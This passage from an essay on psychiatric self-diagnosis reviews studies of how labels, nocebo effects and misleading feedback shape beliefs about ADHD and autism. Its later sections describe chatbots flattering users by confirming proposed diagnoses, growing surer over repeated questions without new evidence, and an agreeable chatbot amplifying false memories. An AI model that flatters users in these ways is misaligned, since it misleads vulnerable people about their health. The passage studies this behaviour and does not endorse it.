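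The philosopher Ian Hacking described a "looping effect", in which labels and people change each other. Broeker and Arnaud (2024), in *Countering essentialism in psychiatric narratives*, explain that people who identify with a label start to behave differently because of it, often without noticing, and that their new behavior then changes what the label means. TikTok users have popularized the idea that ADHD involves "object impermanence", or forgetting about things that are out of sight. The philosopher Owen Chevalier interviewed some of them and found that users apply the term to themselves and revise it, while the platform's algorithm shows it to others who might be interested. The latest revision of the DSM didn't change the official criteria for ADHD, so the loop has changed only the popular meaning so far. Someone who wonders whether she has ADHD may well be comparing herself with the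 popular version.

The nocebo effect works through expectation. A patient who has read that a new drug causes headaches may blame it for an ordinary headache, and then notice more headaches. Sandra and Inzlicht describe experiments in which people watched videos about "wind turbine syndrome", a condition with no scientific basis, and reported headaches and fatigue after hearing sham turbine noise. Someone who expects to have ADHD might start counting lapses of attention that she used to ignore.

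In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis, which holds that campaigns to raise awareness of mental health may be partly responsible for the rise in reported problems across the population. The campaigns help some people recognize real distress that they would otherwise have missed, but others begin to describe milder difficulties as symptoms. For some of them, this makes the difficulties worse. A student who decides that her nerves are an anxiety disorder may stop going to parties, never find out that she could have coped, and become more anxious.

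Sandra and Inzlicht reduce these accounts, and the related theory of "concept creep" (the gradual broadening of ideas such as trauma and disorder), to three shared steps. First, the threshold for calling something a disorder falls. Second, people pay closer attention to their feelings and reinterpret ordinary ones as symptoms. Third, repetition reinforces the new expectations and identity. The third step has the weakest support. Studies found that several large school programs left some pupils feeling worse, but Sandra and Inzlicht acknowledge that none of the studies tested whether self-reinforcement was the reason.

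### A workshop that changed belief but not symptoms

The first of these steps is easier to test. Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Inform and do no harm*, recruited people aged 18 to 25 at a University of Toronto campus, ostensibly to judge the quality of health workshops. None had a psychiatric diagnosis or took psychiatric medication, and all scored below 18 out of 24 on a standard ADHD screening questionnaire. The researchers randomized 262 people, and the final sample included 215, of whom 77 percent were women.

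Participants attended one of three half-hour workshops in groups of 4 to 14. The first presented ADHD much as advocacy groups do, with statistics, descriptions of symptoms, "hidden signs" and a video of a well-known advocate talking about her own diagnosis. At the end, participants wrote about whether they related to any of the symptoms and whether these might mean they had ADHD. The second added "nocebo education", a ten-minute talk beforehand on how negative expectations can lead healthy people to read ordinary experiences as signs of a disorder. Participants in this workshop also wrote about what else might explain their symptoms. The third, used for comparison, was about nightmares, lucid dreams and other odd experiences during sleep.

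Before the workshop, right after it and a week later, participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the percentage who chose 3 or higher.

| Workshop | Before | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28 | 58 | 52 |
| ADHD with nocebo education | 26 | 41 | 35 |
| Sleep | 29 | 27 | 30 |

Right after the workshop, the ADHD group's belief had risen by 0.80 standard deviations compared with the sleep group (confidence interval 0.58 to 1.02). A week later, the difference was still 0.50 (0.28 to 0.72). These are large effects for a half-hour classroom workshop. However, the two groups' reported ADHD symptoms hardly differed after a week (0.09, −0.10 to 0.27). Memory lapses and general distress didn't change either.

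With nocebo education, the rise in belief was about half as large right after the workshop (0.45). After a week it was 0.16 (interval −0.06 to 0.38). Sandra and colleagues say that nocebo education had eliminated the effect by then, but the interval is also consistent with a modest effect. They also can't tell which part worked, because participants got an explanation, an everyday example and a different writing exercise together. Even so, the result is encouraging for such a short intervention, and the researchers suggest adapting it for chatbots.

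The researchers call the new beliefs "false", but no clinician examined the participants to confirm that. People who scored between 14 and 17 on the questionnaire could take part, although 14 is the usual cutoff for being at risk, so some of them may have had ADHD. But the researchers assigned people to workshops at random, so undetected ADHD can't easily explain why belief rose so much more in one group than in another.

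The typical participant in the ADHD group also didn't end up convinced. The median answer moved from 1 to 3, the middle of the scale, so the workshop mostly turned "no" into "maybe". This is good evidence that tentative self-labels are easy to create. It is weaker evidence about how they harden, which is what matters for the invented user, since she had reached "maybe" before she opened the chatbot.

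Belief without symptoms still matters for her case. Participants' initial symptoms had almost no correlation with how much they changed their minds (−0.04). If they had been recognizing a real problem in themselves, those with more symptoms should have changed their minds the most. The correlation is limited evidence, though, because the researchers had excluded everyone with a very high score, and the calculation seems to include the people who only learned about sleep.

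The other half of the finding is better supported. Participants' belief rose and stayed higher for a week, though they reported no more difficulty than before. So if the invented user becomes surer that she has ADHD after a conversation, her doctor shouldn't take this as a sign that her attention has got worse.

Recognizing oneself in a list of symptoms is usually weak evidence. Suppose that nine in ten people with ADHD often lose things, and so do six in ten people without it. Often losing things would then multiply the invented user's odds of having ADHD by 1.5, raising the probability from 30 percent to about 39. A list of such signs can easily seem like stronger evidence than it is, particularly since the signs tend to occur together and shouldn't each count as separate evidence.

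Two earlier experiments that Sandra and colleagues describe had similar results. In one, people who learned a broader definition of trauma were more likely to call a mildly distressing experience of their own traumatic. In the other, online messages that presented anxiety disorder as normal made healthy people more likely to say they had it. Neither experiment made participants more anxious.

### False feedback about oneself

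The Toronto participants heard general information about ADHD. In other studies, people received false information about themselves, which is closer to what a chatbot does when it tells a user that her experience sounds like ADHD.

Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011), in *Misinformation increases symptom reporting*, asked 78 undergraduates to rate their psychological symptoms. In an interview afterwards, the researchers falsely told them they had given two of the symptoms fairly high ratings. The 63 percent of students who didn't notice the discrepancy rated those two symptoms higher a week later than they had at first.

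*Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation* (2018) describes an experiment with 60 undergraduates in which the interviewer raised one of each student's symptom ratings and lowered another. About 82 percent accepted the raised rating and 67 percent the lowered one. Some explained answers they had never given, more often for the raised rating (27 percent) than for the lowered one (8 percent). Some days later, the students' own ratings had moved toward the raised score, while the lowered score had a less clear effect. It may be easier to talk people into a symptom than out of one, though this is a single small experiment.

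The students might just have been too polite to contradict an interviewer. *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* (2019) reduced that pressure by having a bogus computer program give the feedback to 80 participants. The program showed them two of their symptom ratings raised by two points. Forty-nine people accepted both changes, and 35 of them made up explanations for the changes. When they rated their symptoms again, their scores rose sharply for the two altered symptoms and only moderately for the others. So people will also accept false information about their own symptoms from software.

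People notice changes to some kinds of answers more often than others. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), Stille, Norin and Sikström secretly changed people's written answers about a film of a kidnapping. Most participants failed to notice, and most of those who missed the changes later remembered the film in line with the altered answers. But they also cite a study in which participants caught about 90 percent of the changes researchers made to their answers about their own past rule-breaking. How often we lose concentration is a much vaguer question than whether we have ever shoplifted, which may be why symptom ratings are so easy to shift.

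A false explanation can have a similar effect. In *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2017) gave American adults a sham genetic test in two online experiments, with 288 and 599 participants. They told some, chosen at random, that their genes predisposed them to depression, then asked everyone about their symptoms over the previous two weeks. Those told they were predisposed reported more symptoms, even though the result couldn't have changed how they had felt during those weeks.

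According to a review by Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom (2025), *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder*, participants with a supposed genetic risk of depression averaged 13.91 on the depression questionnaire, compared with 11.09 for those without it. That is a small difference on a scale that normally runs to 63. Participants told they were at risk of high blood pressure also reported fewer depressive symptoms than those told they were at risk of depression, so bad news alone doesn't explain the effect. *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms* (Ahn, Bitran and Lebowitz, 2020) describes related experiments in which readers misremembered a fictional character's mild depression as more severe after learning that the character had a genetic predisposition to it.

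These results seem to conflict with the Toronto trial, in which belief rose but symptom reports didn't. One possible reason is that the feedback in the other experiments was personal and appeared to be based on participants' own answers or saliva. Another is that most Toronto participants became no more certain than "maybe". If the first reason is right, a chatbot that comments on a user's own descriptions might affect her symptom reports more than a workshop would, but these studies alone don't establish that.

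This possibility matters because clinicians diagnose ADHD and depression largely from what patients remember and report. If a belief has distorted those memories, it has also shaped the evidence the clinician relies on. The invented user might honestly recall a more distracted childhood than she had. School reports and a parent's memory are valuable partly because her conversations with a chatbot can't have altered them.

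Education can reduce some of these effects. Kaya and colleagues report that a short video explaining that genes don't determine anyone's fate made people less pessimistic after a sham positive result, but they still remembered their symptoms as worse than they had been. A correction might therefore persuade someone to drop a label without correcting the exaggerated memories they had while they believed it.

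### What people gain and lose from a label

Labels also change how people view problems that barely qualify as a disorder. Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, asked 261 Americans to read about three people with borderline symptoms of depression, bipolar disorder or generalized anxiety. Half the readers also learned each person's diagnosis. On five-point scales, they reported more empathy than the other readers (3.43 versus 3.15), considered professional treatment more suitable (4.13 versus 3.81) and expected the problems to last longer (3.11 versus 2.74).

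Most of this came from the bipolar case. The label made no consistent difference for anxiety, perhaps because readers already saw anxiety as a real problem. A second experiment, with 684 people and three other disorders, again found that a label made treatment seem more necessary. The two studies together also provided some evidence that labels made people seem less in control of their problems and less likely to recover. The participants were judging strangers, and people may judge themselves more kindly or more harshly. But Altmann and colleagues cite a study of American college students in which those who labeled themselves depressed felt less control over their symptoms than others with equally severe symptoms. That study can't show which came first, since feeling helpless might also lead someone to adopt the label.

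People who have received a diagnosis also describe both gains and losses. In *Consequences of a Diagnostic Label*, Sims, Michaleff and colleagues (2021) identified 146 qualitative articles and reviews about life after a diagnosis and based their findings on 97. They sorted the consequences into five areas: psychological and social effects, support from others, plans for the future, behavior, and expectations of treatment. A diagnosis could strengthen someone's sense of identity or bring stigma, and it could increase or reduce support. About two thirds of the 97 articles concerned physical conditions such as diabetes, and in all of them the diagnosis was a professional one. Because the research was qualitative, it can't establish how common these effects are.

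Adopting a diagnostic label can have large benefits. A person who has called herself lazy since school may learn that other people have the same trouble, that it has a name and that some things help. PsyPost's *Psychiatrists describe the Rumpelstiltskin effect* explains the idea that a diagnosis can be therapeutic in itself. The effect is named after the fairy tale in which a queen keeps her child by guessing a little man's name. The article mentions a review in which psychiatric labels reduced young people's self-blame and made others more accepting of them. In another study, patients with unexplained symptoms reported more improvement when a doctor gave them a clear label and expressed confidence that they would recover, even without treatment. The doctor's confidence may explain much of the improvement. Expectations can evidently help as well as harm, and a chatbot that mentions ADHD could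 also mention that people manage it well.

A diagnostic label sometimes brings relief and changes how a person interprets their past at the same time. Kaya and colleagues describe interviews with patients whose doctors had explained their depression as a biochemical illness. The patients felt less shame and self-blame, and they also reinterpreted personal experiences that didn't fit the explanation. Veldmeijer had a similar experience while waiting for his autism result, and he too felt better at first.

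An explanation can comfort people even when it is unsound. In another study in the same review, researchers offered people the result of a gene test for vulnerability to depression. Of those who accepted, 92 percent were pleased to have learned the result and none regretted it. Larger studies have since failed to support the link between such genes and depression, so the participants probably learned very little about their risk from the test.

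In *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, Xanthos (2026) warns against drawing too much from the nocebo experiments, which show that expectations can produce symptoms, but not that they produced a particular patient's symptoms. The distress that follows a new diagnosis may also pass. Xanthos cites a review of 16 studies of people without symptoms who received a diagnosis through screening. Their anxiety rose soon afterwards, but evidence of lasting effects was limited and inconsistent. A patient whose diagnosis is taken away may also lose an explanation they relied on, or a route to care. Doctors have to weigh these possible losses before they challenge a hardened self-label.

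### How often people are right about themselves

The case for self-diagnosis depends partly on accuracy. *Self-Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Underhill and Foulkes, 2024) cites a study in which people who believed they had undiagnosed depression or generalized anxiety disorder reported symptoms about as severe as those of people with a professional diagnosis. If social media had misled most of them, we would expect milder symptoms.

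But the study measured symptoms with self-report questionnaires, and people's beliefs about their condition can affect their answers, as Merckelbach's students and Lebowitz and Ahn's participants showed. Such beliefs probably don't explain the whole similarity, since the effect in the genetic experiment was small. The result is also weak evidence about ADHD or autism, where a diagnosis depends on a pattern that began in childhood and other conditions can look much the same.

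Autistic adults also argue that, because autism is lifelong, an adult who suspects it has decades of evidence to draw on. Clinicians long thought of autism mainly as a condition of boys, and many women reached middle age without anyone considering it. Adult assessments are scarce and often expensive. Broeker and Arnaud list cost and waiting time among the main motives for self-diagnosis, and they cite an estimate that an official psychiatric diagnosis can take up to ten years. They also list recognition of difficult experiences, a sense of identity and belonging, and the wish to reduce stigma. Someone who has read about autism for two years, talked to autistic people and asked her mother what she was like at four has collected much of the information a clinician would ask for, so it would be unreasonable to tell her that she can't know anything before a formal assessment.

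This is a good argument, and many of the people who make it are probably right about themselves. It is hard to establish how many, because the people with the best reason to diagnose themselves are often those nobody has assessed. A clinician mainly adds a comparison with other explanations. Broeker and Arnaud cite the philosopher Sam Fellowes, who argues that people who diagnose themselves often consider only the conditions that get the most attention. They may never ask whether social anxiety would fit as well. Clinicians make mistakes too, and Veldmeijer got his autism diagnosis from professionals.

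Broeker and Arnaud worry about essentialism, the belief that a label captures a person's fixed inner nature, not about self-diagnosis itself. They think essentialism can affect even people whose label is correct. For example, an autistic woman might conclude that she could never enjoy teaching, when she would be fine with a smaller class.

Few studies directly compare people with and without a formal diagnosis. One of them, *Seeking validation in the digital age* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2025), analyzed 452,026 posts from r/ADHD, a large Reddit forum. The researchers trained software to recognize whether the writer had a clinical diagnosis or a self-diagnosis, and whether the post sought validation or expressed shame. Self-diagnosed writers sought more confirmation, both from people they knew and from media and online communities. They also expressed more negative views of themselves and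 more internalized stigma, meaning they applied society's negative stereotypes about ADHD to themselves.

The study does not establish that self-diagnosis made them miserable. People may post because they are struggling, and those with a clinical diagnosis may be doing better because they have treatment. The software also misclassified about one post in five when detecting stigma or a negative self-image, and the paper gives the number of users as 19,738 in one place and 188,318 in another. The self-diagnosed group includes people who were only "suspecting things", so it mixes tentative labels with settled ones. The study also did not determine how many of them had ADHD.

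The paper's finding about validation may still be relevant to chatbots. Validation from other people was associated with both positive and negative changes in how writers saw themselves, but these links were weaker among the self-diagnosed. Perhaps reassurance does less to resolve the doubts of people without a formal diagnosis, so they keep looking for more, and a chatbot would provide it every time they asked.

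### Patients who hope for a particular diagnosis

Many people who label themselves eventually see a professional, and their response to the assessment shows how ready they are to revise the label. *Increasing self- and desired psychiatric diagnoses among emerging adults* (Neumann, Steiner-Hofbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 93 Austrian clinical psychologists who carry out diagnostic assessments. Sixty-eight said they saw self-diagnosed patients more often than before, and 70 said the same of patients with a "desired diagnosis", one the patient hopes to receive. ADHD was the most common diagnosis in both groups, followed by autism.

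The psychologists thought these patients mainly wanted relief from guilt, confirmation of an identity and social recognition. They mentioned access to treatment less often. Some patients seemed to answer questions with the diagnosis in mind and had little interest in exploring alternatives. When the result wasn't what they had hoped for, some became distressed, rejected it, criticized the psychologist or went "diagnosis shopping", seeing one clinician after another until somebody agreed. Burgus did something like this when she left the Menninger Clinic and found Braun.

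This survey comes closest here to describing hardened self-labels in ordinary practice, but it gives only the psychologists' side. The researchers emailed about 5,500 psychologists, many of whom wouldn't have qualified because the survey was only for those who did at least one assessment a week. Among those who did qualify, the ones who found such patients exasperating were probably more likely to reply. The respondents were also judging trends from memory and guessing at other people's motives. And everyone they described had agreed to an assessment, which many people with a fixed belief would never do.

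Being upset by the result doesn't prove that a patient's belief has hardened, either. A woman who has waited two years and then hears after a short interview that she makes too much eye contact to be autistic has good reason to seek a second opinion. Asking patients beforehand what result would change their minds would be more informative. Someone who can't think of one probably no longer considers the label tentative. Neumann and colleagues didn't ask about chatbots, so their survey can't show whether patients who had used one were more attached to their label.

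### When a firmer belief helps

A firmer belief is helpful when it follows good evidence and leads to something useful. If the invented user finds school reports full of complaints about her attention, she should become more confident, and she may then get treatment she would otherwise have put off.

Adopting a diagnostic label is most clearly harmful when the label rests on little evidence and stops a person from looking for another cause. For example, a woman might suspect ADHD when she has sleep apnea, which interrupts her breathing at night and leaves her exhausted. If she is only wondering about ADHD, she may mention her snoring to a doctor, but if she is sure, she may buy a planner, join a forum and go on sleeping badly for years. The harm would be greater if the condition she missed were depression.

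It can be hard to judge whether a label helps or harms someone. A person can suffer from a correct label if she concludes that nothing she does will make a difference. A mistaken label can bring real comfort for years, but a later assessment may take that comfort away.

Many of the benefits of a label don't require certainty. Suppose a quiet desk would be worth ten points to a woman if she is autistic, and the embarrassment of asking for one would take away one point if she isn't. Asking makes sense if the chance that she is autistic is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. The same reasoning applies to joining a support group or trying a planner, since she can easily stop. Medication is riskier and requires more confidence, which is one reason a doctor has to prescribe it.

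Relief from self-blame may require more certainty than a label's other benefits do. It is hard to forgive yourself when you only suspect that the label fits, and a person who has felt defective for thirty years may need to be fairly sure of it before it helps her. A firm belief would help her most, but she also has the most to lose if someone encouraged that belief without checking it.

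## How a chatbot replies when a user proposes a label

The chatbot's reply to the invented user's question about ADHD could affect her belief in several ways. It could suggest a label she hadn't considered, such as an anxiety disorder, or agree with the one she proposed. It could reinterpret an ordinary experience as a symptom, for example by calling her boredom in a two-hour meeting "executive dysfunction". It could also ask a leading question that most adults could truthfully answer yes to, such as "Did you daydream a lot at school?" A single reply might do all of this, but researchers have mostly studied these effects separately.

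Safety researchers also distinguish harm that a chatbot starts from harm that a user starts and the chatbot contributes to. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its classification of harmful replies, which includes "overpathologizing", or framing normal emotional reactions as clinical disorders. A chatbot that diagnoses someone who has only complained about a bad week has started the harm. The invented user raised ADHD herself, so the question is how much the reply adds to her existing suspicion.

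### How often models suggest a wrong diagnosis

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco asked three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) to diagnose patients from written descriptions in a DSM casebook. *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-4o, found 76.7 percent of the casebook's diagnoses, but only 40.4 percent of the diagnoses it suggested were correct.

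The researchers then replaced the direct request for a diagnosis with yes-or-no questions, which they adapted from decision trees in a DSM handbook that clinicians use to tell similar disorders apart. The model answered the questions one at a time, and its answers determined whether it reached a given diagnosis. With this method, 65.3 percent of GPT-4o's suggested diagnoses were correct, and it still identified 70.9 percent of the diagnoses in the casebook.

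Dolan (2026), in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, adds that the researchers used some of the 93 cases to refine the questions and the rest for the test. They reworded questions because the models misread some clinical terms. Even so, the models applied the criteria much better when someone made them go through the criteria step by step, which a person typing a question at home is unlikely to do.

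These are old models, so newer results matter more. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 106 cases from the same casebook. When Sarma simply asked for diagnoses, the share of correct suggestions ranged from 53 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 76 percent for OpenAI's o3-pro, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Sarma then had the models compare their own suggestions in pairs and drop any that another diagnosis explained better, which raised o3-pro's share to 78 percent. Today's chatbots run on even later models, and if the trend has continued, they make fewer wrong suggestions, at least about written cases.

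One of the 106 cases had no diagnosis, and every model gave it one. Sarma's prompt said that the patient had "one or more" psychiatric diagnoses, so a model could only get the case right by contradicting the person asking. The result is therefore poor evidence that models tend to find illness where there is none, but it does suggest that they accept the assumptions in a question. "Could this be ADHD?" contains a weaker assumption, but it still points the chatbot toward one answer.

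The casebook also makes the task easier than it would be in real life, because its cases were written for teaching and include the facts a reader needs. *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis by language models, points out that real patients give incomplete or selective accounts. The invented user, for example, hasn't mentioned that she sleeps five hours a night, because it didn't occur to her that it was relevant. Sarma told Dolan he would expect the models to do much worse with real people.

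A smaller study used material closer to what a user might type. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, transcripts of long interviews in which seven Polish people told their life stories. Three had borderline personality disorder (marked by unstable moods, relationships and self-image), three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was healthy. Six experienced clinicians read the same transcripts.

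The models recognized the borderline cases 98 percent of the time, but 27 percent of their borderline diagnoses were wrong. The clinicians caught only two thirds of those cases but never gave the diagnosis wrongly. The models found only 3.5 percent of narcissism cases, while the clinicians found 33 percent. Drożdż and colleagues suspect that the models avoid the word "narcissism" because it sounds like a judgment.

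The models correctly called the healthy person healthy 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the clinicians, which complicates the idea that models overdiagnose. GPT-4o even tended to underdiagnose, calling someone with a personality disorder healthy in 10 of its 18 attempts at the clinical cases. One healthy person is far too few to settle anything, and the clinicians barely agreed with one another. But whether a model overdiagnoses or underdiagnoses evidently depends on the model, the disorder and the way someone asks.

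The models also justified their diagnoses confidently and at length, while the clinicians were brief and cautious. Users can't see how often a chatbot is wrong, and if they judge an answer by how sure it sounds, a wrong one will persuade them about as well as a right one.

### What a confirmation is worth

Even a fairly accurate chatbot would wrongly confirm many self-labels. Suppose 1,000 people who suspect they have ADHD ask a chatbot about it, and 200 of them do have it. Suppose also that the chatbot confirms the suspicion for 77 percent of those 200, a figure taken from GPT-4o's results, and for 30 percent of the other 800. It would then give 154 correct confirmations and 240 wrong ones, so only 39 percent of the people whose suspicion it confirmed would have ADHD.

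This is an illustration, not an estimate. The 77 percent comes from written cases of many disorders, and the other numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often a chatbot wrongly confirms ADHD. The result depends heavily on that rate, as the table shows.

| Share wrongly confirmed among those without ADHD | Correct confirmations | Wrong confirmations | Chance of ADHD after a "yes" |
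|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 154 | 80 | 66% |
| 30% | 154 | 240 | 39% |
| 77% | 154 | 616 | 20% |

The chatbot in the bottom row agrees equally often with everyone, so its yes leaves people at the 20 percent they started from. In the middle row, a yes carries some information. The invented user, who started at 30 percent, could reasonably go up to about 52 percent after hearing it. If she went up to 70 percent, part of the increase would be hardening.

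A chatbot that sometimes disagrees with a proposed label is also useful when it disagrees. With the middle row's numbers, it would disagree with 606 people, 560 of whom don't have ADHD. The other 46 (about 8 percent) do have it, and they might give up on a correct suspicion.

### What agreement does to people's judgment

The best experiments on sycophancy so far are about personal disputes rather than diagnoses. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models did so 48 percent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who was at fault in a dispute, choosing only posts in which the voters had blamed the writer. The models took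 the writer's side in 51 percent of them.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a single reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot agreed with users about as often as commercial products do, and the other did not.

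After the live chat, people who had used the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than users of the other version (1.03, with a confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.26). They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. For the imagined disputes, the gaps in how right people felt were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points. Neither a warm, humanlike style nor telling participants that the reply came from a person made a significant difference, but participants who considered the adviser objective were swayed more.

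This is strong evidence that one short conversation can shift how people judge their own situation. The evidence that agreement makes them surer than they were before is weaker, because these figures compare two chatbots with each other, and some of the gap may come from the critical version making people less sure.

People in a quarrel usually want to be right, whereas the invented user may hope she has ADHD, dread it or just want to know. A sycophantic chatbot therefore has to infer from her wording what she would like to hear. But a chatbot that can recite diagnostic criteria probably seems more objective about ADHD than about a family argument, and the Science experiments suggest this would make its agreement more persuasive.

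Cheng and colleagues also point out that a chatbot can flatter someone while contradicting them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that she did what was right for her, it disagrees with her words but tells her what she hoped to hear. Something similar could happen with labels. If the invented user writes that she is probably just lazy, the chatbot might answer, "You're not lazy. This sounds like ADHD." That reply rejects her explanation, comforts her and supplies a diagnosis. A test that checked only whether chatbots repeat users' claims would miss this kind of flattery.

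### Why training on approval produces agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which teaches it to write plausibly about almost anything. They then refine it with human judgments. In the usual method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the chatbot until the reward model scores its replies highly.

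Training on human ratings can produce a chatbot that flatters users even if nobody intends it. If raters choose the agreeable reply slightly more often than the accurate one, the reward model learns that preference, and training pushes the chatbot toward it over a very large number of examples. Raters also can't check whether the user has ADHD, so they can only judge whether the reply sounds kind and well informed.

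Cheng's participants showed the same preference. They rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In their preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the difference in rated quality at about 9 percent. The preference is modest but consistent, and training on approval amplifies consistent preferences.

Hina Tahseen, a British psychiatrist, compares this with a mistake clinicians learn to avoid. In psychiatry, "collusion" means accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it against observation, relatives' reports or the known pattern of an illness. The patient may be sincere. In *When AI Colludes*, Tahseen (2026) argues that the conditions for something similar exist with chatbots, because nobody assesses how reliable the user's account is, training rewards the chatbot for agreeing with it,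 and nothing corroborates it.

The comparison is useful because a clinician can avoid collusion by testing a patient's account without disbelieving it. Tahseen offers an argument but no new data. Developers also use other methods, such as training models on written principles, which can counteract the tendency to agree. How well these methods work varies between products and versions. According to Tahseen, OpenAI's account of the flattering ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025 shows that changes to the later stages of training, including the use of user feedback, can introduce sycophancy that the underlying model didn't have.

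### Growing surer without new evidence

People tend to ask more than once about something that worries them. In *Reading Too Much Into It*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated questions affect a model's answers. They prepared 604 short first-person stories in which someone else's behavior could mean several things. They asked eight models to explain each story, then used scripted follow-ups to ask twice for a shorter interpretation and finally for a clearer answer. The follow-ups added no new facts about the event.

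At first, fewer than 5 percent of the models' explanations expressed high certainty. By the last turn, the models sounded more certain, offered more comfort and interpreted the event more favorably to the storyteller. The last message asked for a clearer answer, which could have led to firmer wording by itself, so the researchers also sent it without the earlier turns. The answers were then less certain than when the message came at the end of a conversation. So the earlier turns had made the answers firmer, although the evidence hadn't changed.

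Fong and colleagues measured the shift toward the storyteller by scoring each explanation +1 if it put the storyteller in a good light, −1 if it put them in a bad light and 0 if it was neutral. They multiplied each score by one third if the explanation was offered as possible, two thirds if likely and 1 if certain, then averaged the results. The average rose from 3.8 to 17.7 percent over the four turns, where 100 percent would mean that every explanation was favorable and certain.

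In some versions of the stories, the person first mentioned symptoms of depression or social anxiety. After a mention of depression, 38.9 percent of the models' initial explanations of the event were negative, compared with 30.5 percent when depression wasn't mentioned. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring reinterpretation, because only the information about the person's mental health changed. But the models were explaining other people's behavior, not deciding whether the user's own forgetfulness was a symptom.

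The study also has more general limits. All eight models were open ones that anyone can download, some were small and dated, and another model graded their answers. Fong and colleagues did not test how readers reacted. Still, the result suggests that the invented user could get a firmer answer about ADHD just by asking three more times. She might then think the answer was firmer because the chatbot had learned more about her.

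Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, call this risk a "one-person echo chamber", in which people hear their own interpretation repeated and mistake it for outside confirmation. They raise it as background but do not test it, since their experiment is about whether GPT-4o associates ADHD symptoms with women or men.

In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) quote a Reddit user who had discussed a conflict with a colleague and found that ChatGPT "validated all of my perceptions", including that the colleague had been disrespectful. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things, which shows that people sometimes notice when this happens. Noshin and Sultana searched for posts about flattery, so their collection can't show how common such validation is.

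### Leading questions and false memories

A clinician assessing an adult for ADHD has to ask about childhood, and a careful chatbot would too. But the wording of a question can change what someone remembers. Elizabeth Loftus, who ran the original lost-in-the-mall experiment, and researchers at MIT have tested this with chatbots.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false information. One of these was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. Some participants answered on a survey form, some answered a chatbot that only read out the questions,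 and some answered a chatbot that also commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed this last chatbot to agree with participants, so when someone accepted the false detail, it praised their attention and elaborated on the car.

The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants accepted as memories.

| Group | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
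| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that also agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions alone roughly doubled the false memories, even when they were asked on a form. Having a chatbot ask them added little, and that difference could easily be chance. When the chatbot also agreed with the answers, false memories rose by about another ten percentage points. So a chatbot that asks leading questions and then praises the answers would be worse than one that only asks the questions.

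Participants who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were also more confident in their false memories than those who had skipped the questions, and they still were a week later. The gap in false memories narrowed over that week, from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the comparison group made more mistakes as their memory of the video faded.

The experiment used a more misleading chatbot than most people will encounter. It asked questions based on falsehoods, participants believed it was a police chatbot, and it was instructed to agree with them. Participants were also recalling details of a stranger's robbery and had no personal stake in the answers. A user's sense of what she was like at age eight is vaguer and may be easier to influence, but she also has decades of other memories to compare it with.

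The same group found a similar pattern when people read an article. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 180 participants in which a deliberately malicious chatbot that slipped false information into a conversation produced more false memories than a misleading summary did. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the experiment tested only immediate memory, for material of no personal importance.

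A chatbot that asks the invented user "What did your teachers say about you?" lets her remember praise as easily as complaints. If it instead asks "Did your teachers complain that you daydreamed?", it prompts her to look for a complaint, and replying that this is a classic sign of ADHD rewards her for finding one. A chatbot can make this mistake while appearing to do what a good clinician does.

### Characters that claim to be therapists

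On Character.AI, a popular companion platform, users create characters for others to chat with, and many of these characters present themselves as therapists. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested four of the most-used therapist characters and one psychiatrist character in *No license required*, written for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. The psychiatrist's profile read, "I can provide a diagnosis." One therapist's profile described the character as licensed, although the platform's rules forbid characters that give medical advice.

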